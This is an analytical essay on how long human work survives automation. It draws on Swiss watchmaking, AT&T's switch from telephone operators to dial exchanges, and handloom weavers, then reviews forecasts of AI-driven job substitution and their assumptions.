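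Swiss watch production fell from 96 million in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Causes included competition from quartz watches and exchange rates that favoured Japanese makers. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that the Swiss share of world watch exports dropped from 55% to roughly 30% by value in about a decade, and from 45% to 10% by volume. In 1983 the historian David Landes wrote that the time of the Swiss master craftsmen had "come and probably gone". By 2008 Switzerland again had 55% of world export value, and mechanical watches had led the recovery.

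Raffaelli studied archives and interviewed people in the industry to find out how this happened. He concludes that watchmakers changed what people thought a watch was for. They sold it first as a precision instrument, then as a fashion accessory, and finally as a luxury.

Blancpain was an early example. Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought the nearly defunct brand in 1981 for 22,000 francs and advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. Its sales reached almost 9 million francs by 1985 and 56 million by 1991. Biver treated accuracy as unimportant, because hardly anyone needs to know the time to a fraction of a second. Customers were still buying watches, but for a different purpose, so this was closer to relocation than to retrenchment.

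The published version of the study, Raffaelli (2019), in *Technology Reemergence*, aims to build a theory from this one industry, and an industry chosen because it recovered can't show how often such efforts fail. Nor can it easily separate the watchmakers' marketing from the growth in the number of rich buyers. The industry's own explanation of its recent growth in India, in FH's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), includes a growing middle and upper class. (FH is the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry.)

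Quartz also helped save the Swiss industry. Production rebounded to 60 million watches by 1985, mostly because of the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch that machines could assemble in seconds. Raffaelli's account is about mechanical watches, but Swiss watchmakers survived the 1980s by selling both mechanical and quartz watches.

### How small a thriving niche can be

FH (2025) separates mechanical from electronic watches in its export figures, which cover nearly all Swiss production:

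| Swiss wristwatch exports | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical watches | 7.5 million | 5.4 million |
| Value of mechanical watches | 16.3 billion francs | 21.2 billion francs |
| Average mechanical watch | 2,170 francs | 3,950 francs |
| Electronic watches | 16.2 million | 10.0 million |
| Value of electronic watches | 3.6 billion francs | 3.6 billion francs |
| Average electronic watch | 220 francs | 360 francs |

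In 2024 mechanical watches made up 35% of the watches Switzerland exported but 86% of their value. Switzerland exported 5.4 million of them that year, equal to about 6% of its total watch output in 1974, when quartz was still rare. Yet by 2008 its share of world watch exports by value had fully recovered.

The niche is even smaller as a share of the world market. Switzerland makes 2% of the world's watches each year and earns almost 45% of the revenue, according to Works in Progress. If mechanical watches make up the same share of Swiss production and revenue as they do of Swiss exports, Swiss mechanical watches account for about 0.7% of the watches made worldwide and a little under 40% of the revenue. These figures are rough and depend on what counts as a watch. FH's *Horlogerie mondiale* (2025) excludes smartwatches from its world trade statistics, although Apple now rivals Rolex as the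 largest watch company by revenue.

Even within this niche, expensive watches account for most of the value. HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics (Full Digest)*, a compilation of FH data, shows that watches with an export price above 3,000 francs made up 13% of units exported in 2025 but 80% of the value.

The number of watches Switzerland exports is still falling. It exported 14.6 million of all kinds in 2025, 51% below the 2011 peak, according to Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley's ninth annual Swiss watch report*. FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* reports that employment in the industry fell by 1.3% that year. In one small sign of wider demand, exports of mechanical watches priced below 500 francs rose by 23.8% in volume in the first half of 2026, according to FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*.

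An industry's sales can therefore recover in value without recovering in volume, and the recovery can take decades. Someone who lost a job in a Swiss watch factory in 1975 would have waited about thirty years for the industry to regain its old share of export value.

Demand for an old product doesn't guarantee work for the people who used to make it. In the 1980s Nicolas Hayek, who ran the merged company behind Swatch, Omega and Longines, moved production into a few highly automated plants and stopped the prestigious brands from making their own movements (the working parts of a watch). A buyer who insists on a mechanical watch can still get one made largely by machines. Vinyl records, another revived product that Raffaelli mentions, are similar in that few collectors care how many workers ran the press.

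### When the buyer wants a person

For some services, the person is part of what the customer is buying. In *Technology will take our jobs?*, a World Economic Forum article, Letzing points out that people still pay to hear pianists more than a century after the invention of the player piano. The audience at a piano competition could listen to superb recordings of the same pieces at home, but they come to hear how a particular person plays them.

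Chess is an even clearer case. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human player. Spectators still follow tournaments between people because they want to know which person will win, and a program that plays better moves doesn't replace that. But only a small number of players can make a living from chess, and a few famous ones get most of the attention.

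Music also shows where this preference stops. People insist on a live performer when they come for the performance, but accept a recording when the music accompanies something else. A café owner who wants pleasant background music can play a recording. When films acquired sound, cinemas dismissed the musicians who had accompanied silent films, and audiences kept coming.

Letzing reports that the number of people employed as musicians in the European Union rose by nearly 30% between 2021 and 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the increase may be recovery from 2021, when pandemic restrictions were still closing concert halls. The period also ended before AI systems could produce convincing songs cheaply.

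People often name care as the safest kind of human work. The economist Christopher Pissarides told Letzing that jobs which depend on feeling and empathy are likely to last longest. That is plausible for sitting with a frightened patient, but less so for the lifting, cleaning and record-keeping that take up much of a carer's day. Some patients might rather have a machine help them wash. Their preference may not decide the matter, because an insurer or a government often pays and has its own view of what is worth the money.

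Hotels and restaurants can sell both automated and human service. A cheap hotel might let guests check in by phone, while an expensive one keeps a receptionist who remembers their names. Human service would then survive as a luxury feature, as the mechanical movement did in watches. The number of receptionists who keep their jobs would depend on how many guests choose the expensive hotel.

### Does demand for human service grow with income?

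The optimistic argument starts from the idea that machines make people richer by making most things cheaper. If people want more human attention as they get richer, they will spend some of the gain on it, which will create jobs for workers whom machines have replaced elsewhere.

Suppose a household earns 50,000 a year and buys 100 hours of human service at 20 an hour, spending 4% of its income. Wages then double, as does the household's income, so an hour costs 40. If the household now buys 150 hours, it spends 6,000, or 6% of its income. It buys 50% more of the service even though the service has become more expensive compared with everything else.

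The argument depends on who receives the extra income. Suppose ten such households together buy 1,000 hours. If the income of all ten doubles, they buy 1,500. If one household gets the entire gain, the other nine still buy 900 hours, so the rich one would have to buy 600 by itself to reach the same total. It might do so, or it might buy fewer hours from better-known people.

Swiss watch exports suggest that buyers can spend more on the old way of making something without creating more work for the people who make it. Between 2018 and 2024, the value of Swiss mechanical watch exports rose by 30% while the number of watches fell by 29%. Some of the higher price per watch may pay for extra hours of skilled work, but some certainly pays for gold, which reached record prices in 2025.

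### Large price gaps and convincing imitations

People who say they prefer human service may still choose a machine if it is much cheaper. For example, a customer who would pay up to 25 more for service from a person would choose a person charging 100 over a machine costing 80. If the machine's price fell to 10, the gap would be 90, and the same customer would choose the machine even though their preference hadn't changed. In the threshold model, users switch one group after another as the new technology's price falls, and those who mildly prefer people would be among the first. Asking people whether they like human service, without naming both prices, can't show how large the price gap must be before they switch.

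A useful experiment would have people spend their own money, tell them truthfully who or what did the work, and vary the price gap between human and machine work until most of them switched. The growth in musicians' jobs and the survival of chess tournaments don't show what customers would do if an acceptable machine version cost a tenth as much.

Some watch buyers do pay far more for the old technology. The average mechanical watch that Switzerland exports costs eleven times as much as the average electronic one, and a basic quartz movement sells for about a dollar. But a luxury watch shows other people something about its owner, so a high price can be part of the appeal. Few people would value an expensive human bookkeeper for the same reason. The preference for human work seems most likely to survive a large price gap where other people can see the choice, or where the customer is paying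 for the encounter itself.

Buyers also have to know what they are getting. If a machine-made product passes for a handmade one, its seller can charge the handmade price, and honest makers lose the premium that kept them in business. The watch industry spends heavily to prevent this. FH reports removing more than 1.3 million online advertisements for fake Swiss watches in 2025. It also helped Belgian police with 1,882 high-end watches seized from a jeweller in Antwerp. About half were counterfeit, altered or stolen, and some of the fakes were very good and came with forged certificates.

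AI makes it easy to create the same problem in music and writing, where an expert has no physical object to open and inspect. In 2025 two AI-generated albums appeared online under the name of the English folk singer Emily Portman. Portman called one of them "vacuous and pristine", most fans seemed to agree, and Letzing reports estimated royalties of less than $6 per track after several weeks. This may show that listeners reject such music, or only that these two albums were bad. Imitations good enough to fool everybody would never have made the news.

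## How long does human work last once a machine can do it?

Telephone operators went on connecting calls for almost ninety years after the invention of a machine that could do it. Almon Strowger invented the first automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, the company that dominated American telephone service, introduced its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records and census data to find out why the change took so long.

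### Why AT&T needed until 1978

In a manual exchange, a light came on at the switchboard when a caller was waiting. The operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the right socket, or passed the call to a second operator who did. With a dial telephone, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

The ninety years partly reflect an early starting date. Strowger's machine could connect calls in 1889, but for about thirty years automatic equipment didn't work well enough for AT&T to want it. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service, and it didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended it for large cities, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%.

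Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A Fisher–Pry curve through those two points takes about 38 years to rise from 10% to 90% and leaves just under 1% of telephones without a dial in 1978. The fit is rough because the Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed installation. Still, the last manual exchanges look more like the end of a slow substitution than a lasting niche.

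AT&T was slow to replace operators partly because so much of its business depended on them. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who didn't know a number. In big cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, which didn't work on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T added letters to the dial so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

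Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines some work of its own with call switching. Automating both parts saves α, half from each, and using the same kind of technology for both saves a further β because they fit together. If the activity would otherwise cost 1, the possible costs are:

| | Cost | Cost if α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 |
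|---|---|---|
| Both parts manual | 1 − β | 0.80 |
| Only switching automated | 1 − α/2 | 0.85 |
| Both parts automated | 1 − α − β | 0.50 |

In this example, automating switching alone raises the cost, although automating everything would cut it by more than a third. This happens whenever β is more than half of α. Automating everything also requires new equipment for every activity, so a firm may be right to wait until the machines improve or its market grows. It may then automate everything at once.

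Feigenbaum and Gross use AT&T's records and changes in its workforce as evidence. After a city switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. This is good evidence that AT&T had to reorganise, but it doesn't show how many years of delay the reorganisation caused, and Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure β.

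Most of the obstacles to automation came from the links between call switching and the rest of AT&T. The operator's own job was easier to break up, and the company gave some of her remaining tasks to other workers. Exposure scores start from a list of the tasks in an occupation, so they would have missed much of what held automation back.

Once AT&T had started to automate, the size of the local market mattered most. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. In the model that Feigenbaum and Gross use for this, the cost of manual service grows in proportion to the number of possible connections. An exchange with ten times as many subscribers would therefore save about a hundred times as much by automating. AT&T did automate the big cities first:

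| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

The model probably exaggerates the advantage of size, since operators' work depends on how many calls people make, not how many they could make. Small rural exchanges also had their own reason to automate, since they were hard to staff around the clock. Some of those run by AT&T's independent competitors installed Strowger's switches early.

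Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly is enough to explain the delay, because regulation encouraged the company to invest in equipment, which it could use to justify higher prices. They also point out that other countries took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show how quickly competing companies would have automated.

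### What happened to the operators

The number of operators went on growing for a decade after AT&T began to replace them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, counted them in the American census:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Operators at switchboards in other industries | 2,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |
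| Share of telephone-industry operators who were young, white, American-born women | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |

In 1930, when about a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials, the telephone industry employed more operators than in any earlier census, because telephone use had grown so much. Over the next ten years, the share of telephones with dials nearly doubled, but the number of operators across all industries fell by only 5%.

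The last row of the table shows an earlier sign of decline. Telephone companies recruited mainly young, white, American-born women, so the fall in their share suggests that hiring had slowed, much as the rising age of farm horses reflected a fall in breeding. Their share also fell because the calls that still needed an operator, such as long-distance ones, were more complicated, and companies preferred experienced women for them.

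In any one city, the change was sudden. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the "cutover" from manual switchboards to automatic equipment took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these cutovers from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that had a cutover by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. The timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in the city fell by 50 to 80%.

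To learn what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers traced about 27,000 operators using family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a cutover.

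An operator whose city had switched was about 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job ten years later, a reduction of roughly a third. The effect was larger for women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of it. They were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators who had work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

These averages understate the damage to women who wanted to stay. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many of those in the sample would have left even without a cutover. A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross quote, traced 78 operators a year after they lost their jobs to dial switching. The telephone company had rehired 18 and 33 had found work in other industries, but many had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

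Young women who reached working age after the cutover did better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in cities that had kept their operators. More of them worked as typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and more worked in restaurants, where pay was lower. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had dropped substantially, though the wage data are limited.

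Expecting the same from every kind of automation would be risky. A cutover eliminated about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, while offices were hiring many women. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places the Depression had hit hard. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI could affect a much larger share of employment. A technology that replaced operators, typists and waitresses at the same time would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to take.

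### Weavers who stayed on for less pay

American operators mostly lost their jobs rather than keeping them at lower wages. British handloom weavers, who worked at home, competed with machines for decades by accepting lower and lower pay.

Machines at first made handloom weavers prosperous. When factories began to spin cheap cotton yarn in the 1780s, demand for weavers to turn it into cloth soared, as Allen (2016) explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. Then power looms spread, cloth became cheaper, and this "golden age" gave way to poverty and unemployment.

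By the usual historical estimates, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in both 1820 and 1830, roughly 120,000 in 1840, 40,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Their pay fell much earlier. A weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, less than 10 by 1820 and about 6 by 1830. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers lost less buying power than these figures suggest, but *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) still describes the fall in real wages as precipitous.

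Power looms don't fully explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay, which had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 of the machines. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so the high earnings of the golden age had drawn in a great many people, who were competing with one another for work before power looms became a threat.

Salter's scrapping rule helps explain why handloom weavers stayed. A weaver already had a loom and the skill to use it, so weaving was worthwhile as long as it paid better than anything else he could do. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that he had few other options. Low pay also made handwoven cloth cheaper for merchants, which gave them less reason to invest in power looms. Anyone counting weavers in 1830 would have seen no decline, although the job no longer provided a decent living.

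India still had about 3.5 million handloom workers in 2019–20, according to a government census that counted weavers and people in related jobs such as winding yarn. That was down from about 4.3 million ten years earlier. Low pay is again one reason that handweaving survives. About two-thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month (around $70 at the time), and most of the weavers were women, many of them working at home in villages with little other employment. Some buyers will also pay extra for a handwoven sari. A 1985 law reserves certain kinds of cloth for handlooms, although power-loom owners often ignore it. It is hard to say how many of these jobs depend on the law, since all these causes operate together.

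Firemen on American diesel locomotives are a clearer case of a job that survived by agreement. On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler supplied with fuel and water. A diesel has no boiler to drive it, but in 1937 the railways agreed with the firemen's union to carry a fireman on most diesels anyway. By around 1960 almost no steam locomotives were left in regular service, yet the railways still employed tens of thousands of firemen. In 1963 an arbitration board set up by Congress allowed the railways to phase out most of the positions on freight trains and in rail yards. The agreement had kept the job going for a generation after its main task began to disappear, and nobody could have predicted that from the diesel's capabilities alone.

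### How many occupations has automation ended?

Automation has completely eliminated very few occupations. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

Census officials rename and merge categories when an occupation becomes small, so Bessen looked at every case in which they had done this. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 other occupations vanished because they lost their customers, as boardinghouse keepers did, and five because they became technologically obsolete, as telegraph operators did. In all, about one occupation in seven disappeared in sixty years.

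Bessen counts only one occupation eliminated by automation, the elevator operator, because he defines automation narrowly. He excludes telegraph operators because people stopped sending telegrams, rather than having a machine send them, although that distinction would have mattered little to an operator who lost her job to the telephone. He also excludes self-service, such as airport kiosks where passengers print their own tickets, because it moves work to the customer. But passengers in an automatic elevator press the button themselves, so even his one example is partly self-service.

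A bigger problem is that an occupation can survive while losing most of its jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still counts switchboard operators, a category that includes people who work for answering services. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* put their number at 226,890, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* put it at 132,680. By about 2023, the BLS estimated only 43,830, a fall of 81% in some twenty years, but Bessen's method would still count the occupation as a survivor. Telephone operators who look up numbers and sort out billing problems are a separate category, which had already shrunk to 29,290 people in the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*.

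Employers cut the number of switchboard operators but kept paying the rest roughly the same real wage. The median operator earned $10.19 an hour in 2002 and $17.67 in the latest of these figures, an increase of 73%, which is about as much as consumer prices rose. The early handloom weavers, by contrast, kept their work but lost most of their pay. Someone tracking only jobs or only wages would therefore have missed one of these declines.

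Typists have also become rare, because most office workers now do their own typing. Designers took over much of the work of typesetters. Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set it and then redid it after each round of corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers make the changes themselves, so employers needed fewer typesetters and more designers. In both cases the work still needed a person, but the old job shrank because software made it easy for someone else to do it.

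Bessen argues that partial automation, unlike complete automation, can increase employment if lower prices bring in enough new customers. He reports that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Acemoglu and Johnson, by contrast, write that a smaller number of power-loom workers replaced the British handloom weavers. The two accounts are compatible because Bessen counts everyone who wove, by hand or by machine, over a whole century. The occupation could therefore have grown even though mechanisation ruined the people who were in it at the start.

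Growth of this kind may also be temporary. Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over part of the job, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year after 2000. Since his data end in the early 2010s, teller employment has fallen as customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches. Bessen acknowledges that something similar happened in weaving, where demand eventually grew too slowly to make up for the jobs that further improvements eliminated.

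### When technology reduces demand for an occupation

The cases of telephone operators and bank tellers suggest that it matters how much of a job a machine can do. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) tested this across American occupations over more than a century in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They argue that whether a technology raises or lowers demand for an occupation depends on how exposed its tasks are on average and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them.

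Suppose two occupations each have four tasks that take ten hours a week each. In the first, a machine does a quarter of every task. In the second, it does all of one task and none of the others. Average exposure is 25% in both occupations, and both workers save ten hours a week. The second worker can spend that time on the three tasks the machine can't do, but the first has only tasks that the machine partly does. Schmidt and colleagues give the automatic telephone exchange as an example of broad exposure, and software that handles academics' expense claims as one of narrow exposure.

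The researchers measured exposure by comparing patents with descriptions of what people did at work. A language model listed the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The researchers then converted the lists and the patents into numerical vectors, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and counted a task as exposed if new patents closely matched it.

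Inventors may target jobs that are already growing or shrinking, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. To reduce this problem, Schmidt and colleagues used breakthroughs in one field that later led to inventions in another. For example, advances in data storage led to new computing technology in the 1980s and 1990s, for reasons that had little to do with demand for any particular kind of clerk.

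Employment later grew more slowly in occupations with higher average exposure. Among occupations with the same average exposure, it grew faster in those whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The pattern held in most periods but not between 1880 and 1920, when census definitions of many occupations changed.

The kind of task also mattered. Exposure of manual tasks to new inventions was associated with job losses throughout the period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job gains until about the 1960s and losses afterwards, as computers began to replace mental work that earlier inventions had made more valuable. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with other people had no consistent relationship with job gains or losses. This somewhat supports the common belief that such work is safer, but the belief has been little tested because few inventions in the period were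 aimed at that work.

Employment fell among people already working in exposed occupations, so young people avoiding those occupations can explain only part of the losses. Average exposure had its largest effect on the oldest workers, which matches what happened to telephone operators over 25. Younger workers gained the most when only a few tasks were exposed, perhaps because they could shift more easily to the remaining tasks.

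The task lists are a weak point, since a language model describing a clerk's work in 1880 may draw on what later writers thought clerks did. The method is also better suited to finding which occupations will shrink than when they will, because patents record inventions, not purchases. Strowger patented his switch in 1891, almost thirty years before AT&T used one.

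## What do forecasts of AI substitution predict, and what do they assume?

Many of the best-known AI forecasts judge how exposed a job is by comparing its tasks with what the technology can do. Others give dates for what AI will be able to do, and only a few predict how much human work it will replace by a particular year. A highly exposed job can keep growing for decades. Someone who compared telephone operators' tasks with Strowger's patent in 1891 would have correctly judged the job highly exposed, but the telephone industry went on hiring more operators until about 1930.

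### Exposure studies

The most quoted figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could entirely take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, based on how much it needed abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.

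This method gives everyone in an occupation the same probability, so a bookkeeper who spends half the week negotiating with customers counts the same as one who only enters invoices. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used surveys of what individual workers did and estimated the American figure at 9%.

Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might become possible over "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Their 47% figure is therefore a forecast of the share of jobs that could be automated, though many people have read it as a forecast of the share that would be.

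Studies of language models score tasks instead of whole occupations. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 label about 19,000 tasks from a US government database. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed for it without lowering the quality of the result. Some tasks met this test with the model alone, while others would also need software that developers had yet to build around it.

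Suppose a payroll clerk has ten tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for two of them, and a model with extra software could do so for another four. The clerk's exposure is 20% counting only the first two tasks and 60% counting all six. Eloundou and colleagues' middle measure gives half weight to the four that need software, which makes the clerk's exposure 40%.

Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, and 19% had at least half. If a payroll clerk has ten equally long tasks and AI halves the time needed for six of them, 60% of the clerk's tasks are exposed, but the clerk saves 30% of the working week. So 60% exposure doesn't mean that AI could replace 60% of payroll clerks.

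Later studies have refined the scoring and extended it to other countries. A 2025 index from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, put a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% in the most exposed group. The researchers expected most of these jobs to change rather than disappear.

An exposure score doesn't predict when substitution will happen because it leaves out the factors that determine its speed, such as the price of the new technology, the cost of switching and the number of employers who have started to buy. A clerk's score can rise from 60% to 80% when a better model comes out, even if no employer has changed anything.

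Turning exposure into a dated forecast requires assumptions about price and adoption. In 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey assumed that employers would automate a task only once a machine cost less than the wages it replaced, and that use would then spread gradually. According to *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (Robusto, 2025), McKinsey forecast that by 2030 automation, including AI, would take over tasks that account for roughly 30% of American working hours. McKinsey expected new occupations and activities to offset the losses, and predicted growing demand for labour even in the occupations most susceptible to generative AI.

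### Every task or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers mostly forecast when machines will be able to do people's work, rather than when they will replace people. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

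Both questions were about feasibility, and the researchers told respondents not to consider adoption, so the 69-year gap is not an estimate of how long employers would need to adopt the machines. The researchers also told respondents to leave out work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of everything that holds a job together, or of particular jobs that seemed hard to automate. Either way, the gap is mostly evidence that these forecasts depend on how the question is worded. The date for occupations also moved 48 years closer in a single year, from 2164 in the previous survey.

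AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and recommends reporting a range. In that analysis, researchers gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range reflects what the researchers believed more fairly than a single date would.

### What economists expect if AI progresses quickly

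Economists have made some of the few forecasts that separate what AI can do from the effects it will have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people.

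They were then asked to assume rapid progress and predict labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025. The median economist predicted 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, and attributed roughly half of the decline to AI. AI's part of the decline would be about five million people in 2030.

If such machines arrive only around 2030, employers will have had almost no time to buy them by then, which makes the 2030 figure less surprising. The 2050 forecast is more informative because it allows twenty years for adoption and still has more than half of adults in the labour force. The economists were very unsure about it, with an 80% range from 45.5% to 61%.

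In their written reasons, some forecasters cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others pointed to work that would still depend on people, or to the time it takes to build data centres and power plants. Labour force participation doesn't measure all the damage that substitution can do, because a telephone operator who lost her job and became a waitress on lower pay was still in the labour force.

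Workers disagree about how much AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the AI company Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their present work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

Anthropic's staff may know more about what is coming, but they may also have jobs that suit AI unusually well. Among the staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who used AI at work. People with so much to gain tend to switch first, so their experience is a poor guide to everyone else's.

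In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

### Company leaders and other fast forecasts

In the best-known substitution forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

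On the Fisher–Pry curve, a new technology goes from 10% to 50% of use in half its takeover time. If AI already did 10% of this work in 2025 and does half of it in 2030, its takeover time is ten years. If it did only 1% in 2025, the takeover time is just under five. Older technologies usually took 15 to 30 years, although hybrid corn in Iowa took about four. Employers could also respond to cheaper office work by wanting more of it. AI would then have to do more than half of the work to eliminate half of the jobs, so the forecast would require an even faster takeover.

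The unemployment figure is a separate and larger claim. Suppose entry-level white-collar workers make up 12% of the labour force and unemployment starts at 4%. If half of them lose their jobs and none finds another, unemployment rises to 10%. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to eliminate many other jobs, or the displaced workers would have to cut their spending enough to put other people out of work.

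Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes Elon Musk as saying that in a good future "probably none of us will have a job". The quoted prediction has no date, so nobody can check whether it was right.

Other fast forecasts are about capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They had recently expected it later, but changed their minds after an outside estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

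They define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI systems for its research than employ the best human team without AI. This comes closer to a substitution forecast than most capability forecasts do, because it concerns an employer's choice. But it covers one occupation at companies that build the technology, already own the computers and have strong reasons to use it. An insurer deciding whether to replace its claims staff is in a very different position.

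### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main argument for slow substitution in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. (Sayash Kapoor is not the Rahul Kapoor who studied lithography machines.) They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but over decades.

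Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own speed. A laboratory can release a much better model in a few months, but a hospital that wants to use it must test it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time directing and checking AI, so some of the work left to people would be new.

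In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument and compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The two views differ on dates and on whether AI will remain a tool whose effects depend on the people and organisations that use it. AI that could run organisations itself could remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

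Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added an explicit exception to the argument, defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. He argues that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, again predicted that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would.

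This forecast probably fits the history of mills and telephone exchanges best, but it is hard to test. It gives no figure for the share of work AI will do by a given year, and "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty. If change comes much faster than expected, supporters could attribute the speed to the discontinuity that the argument excludes.

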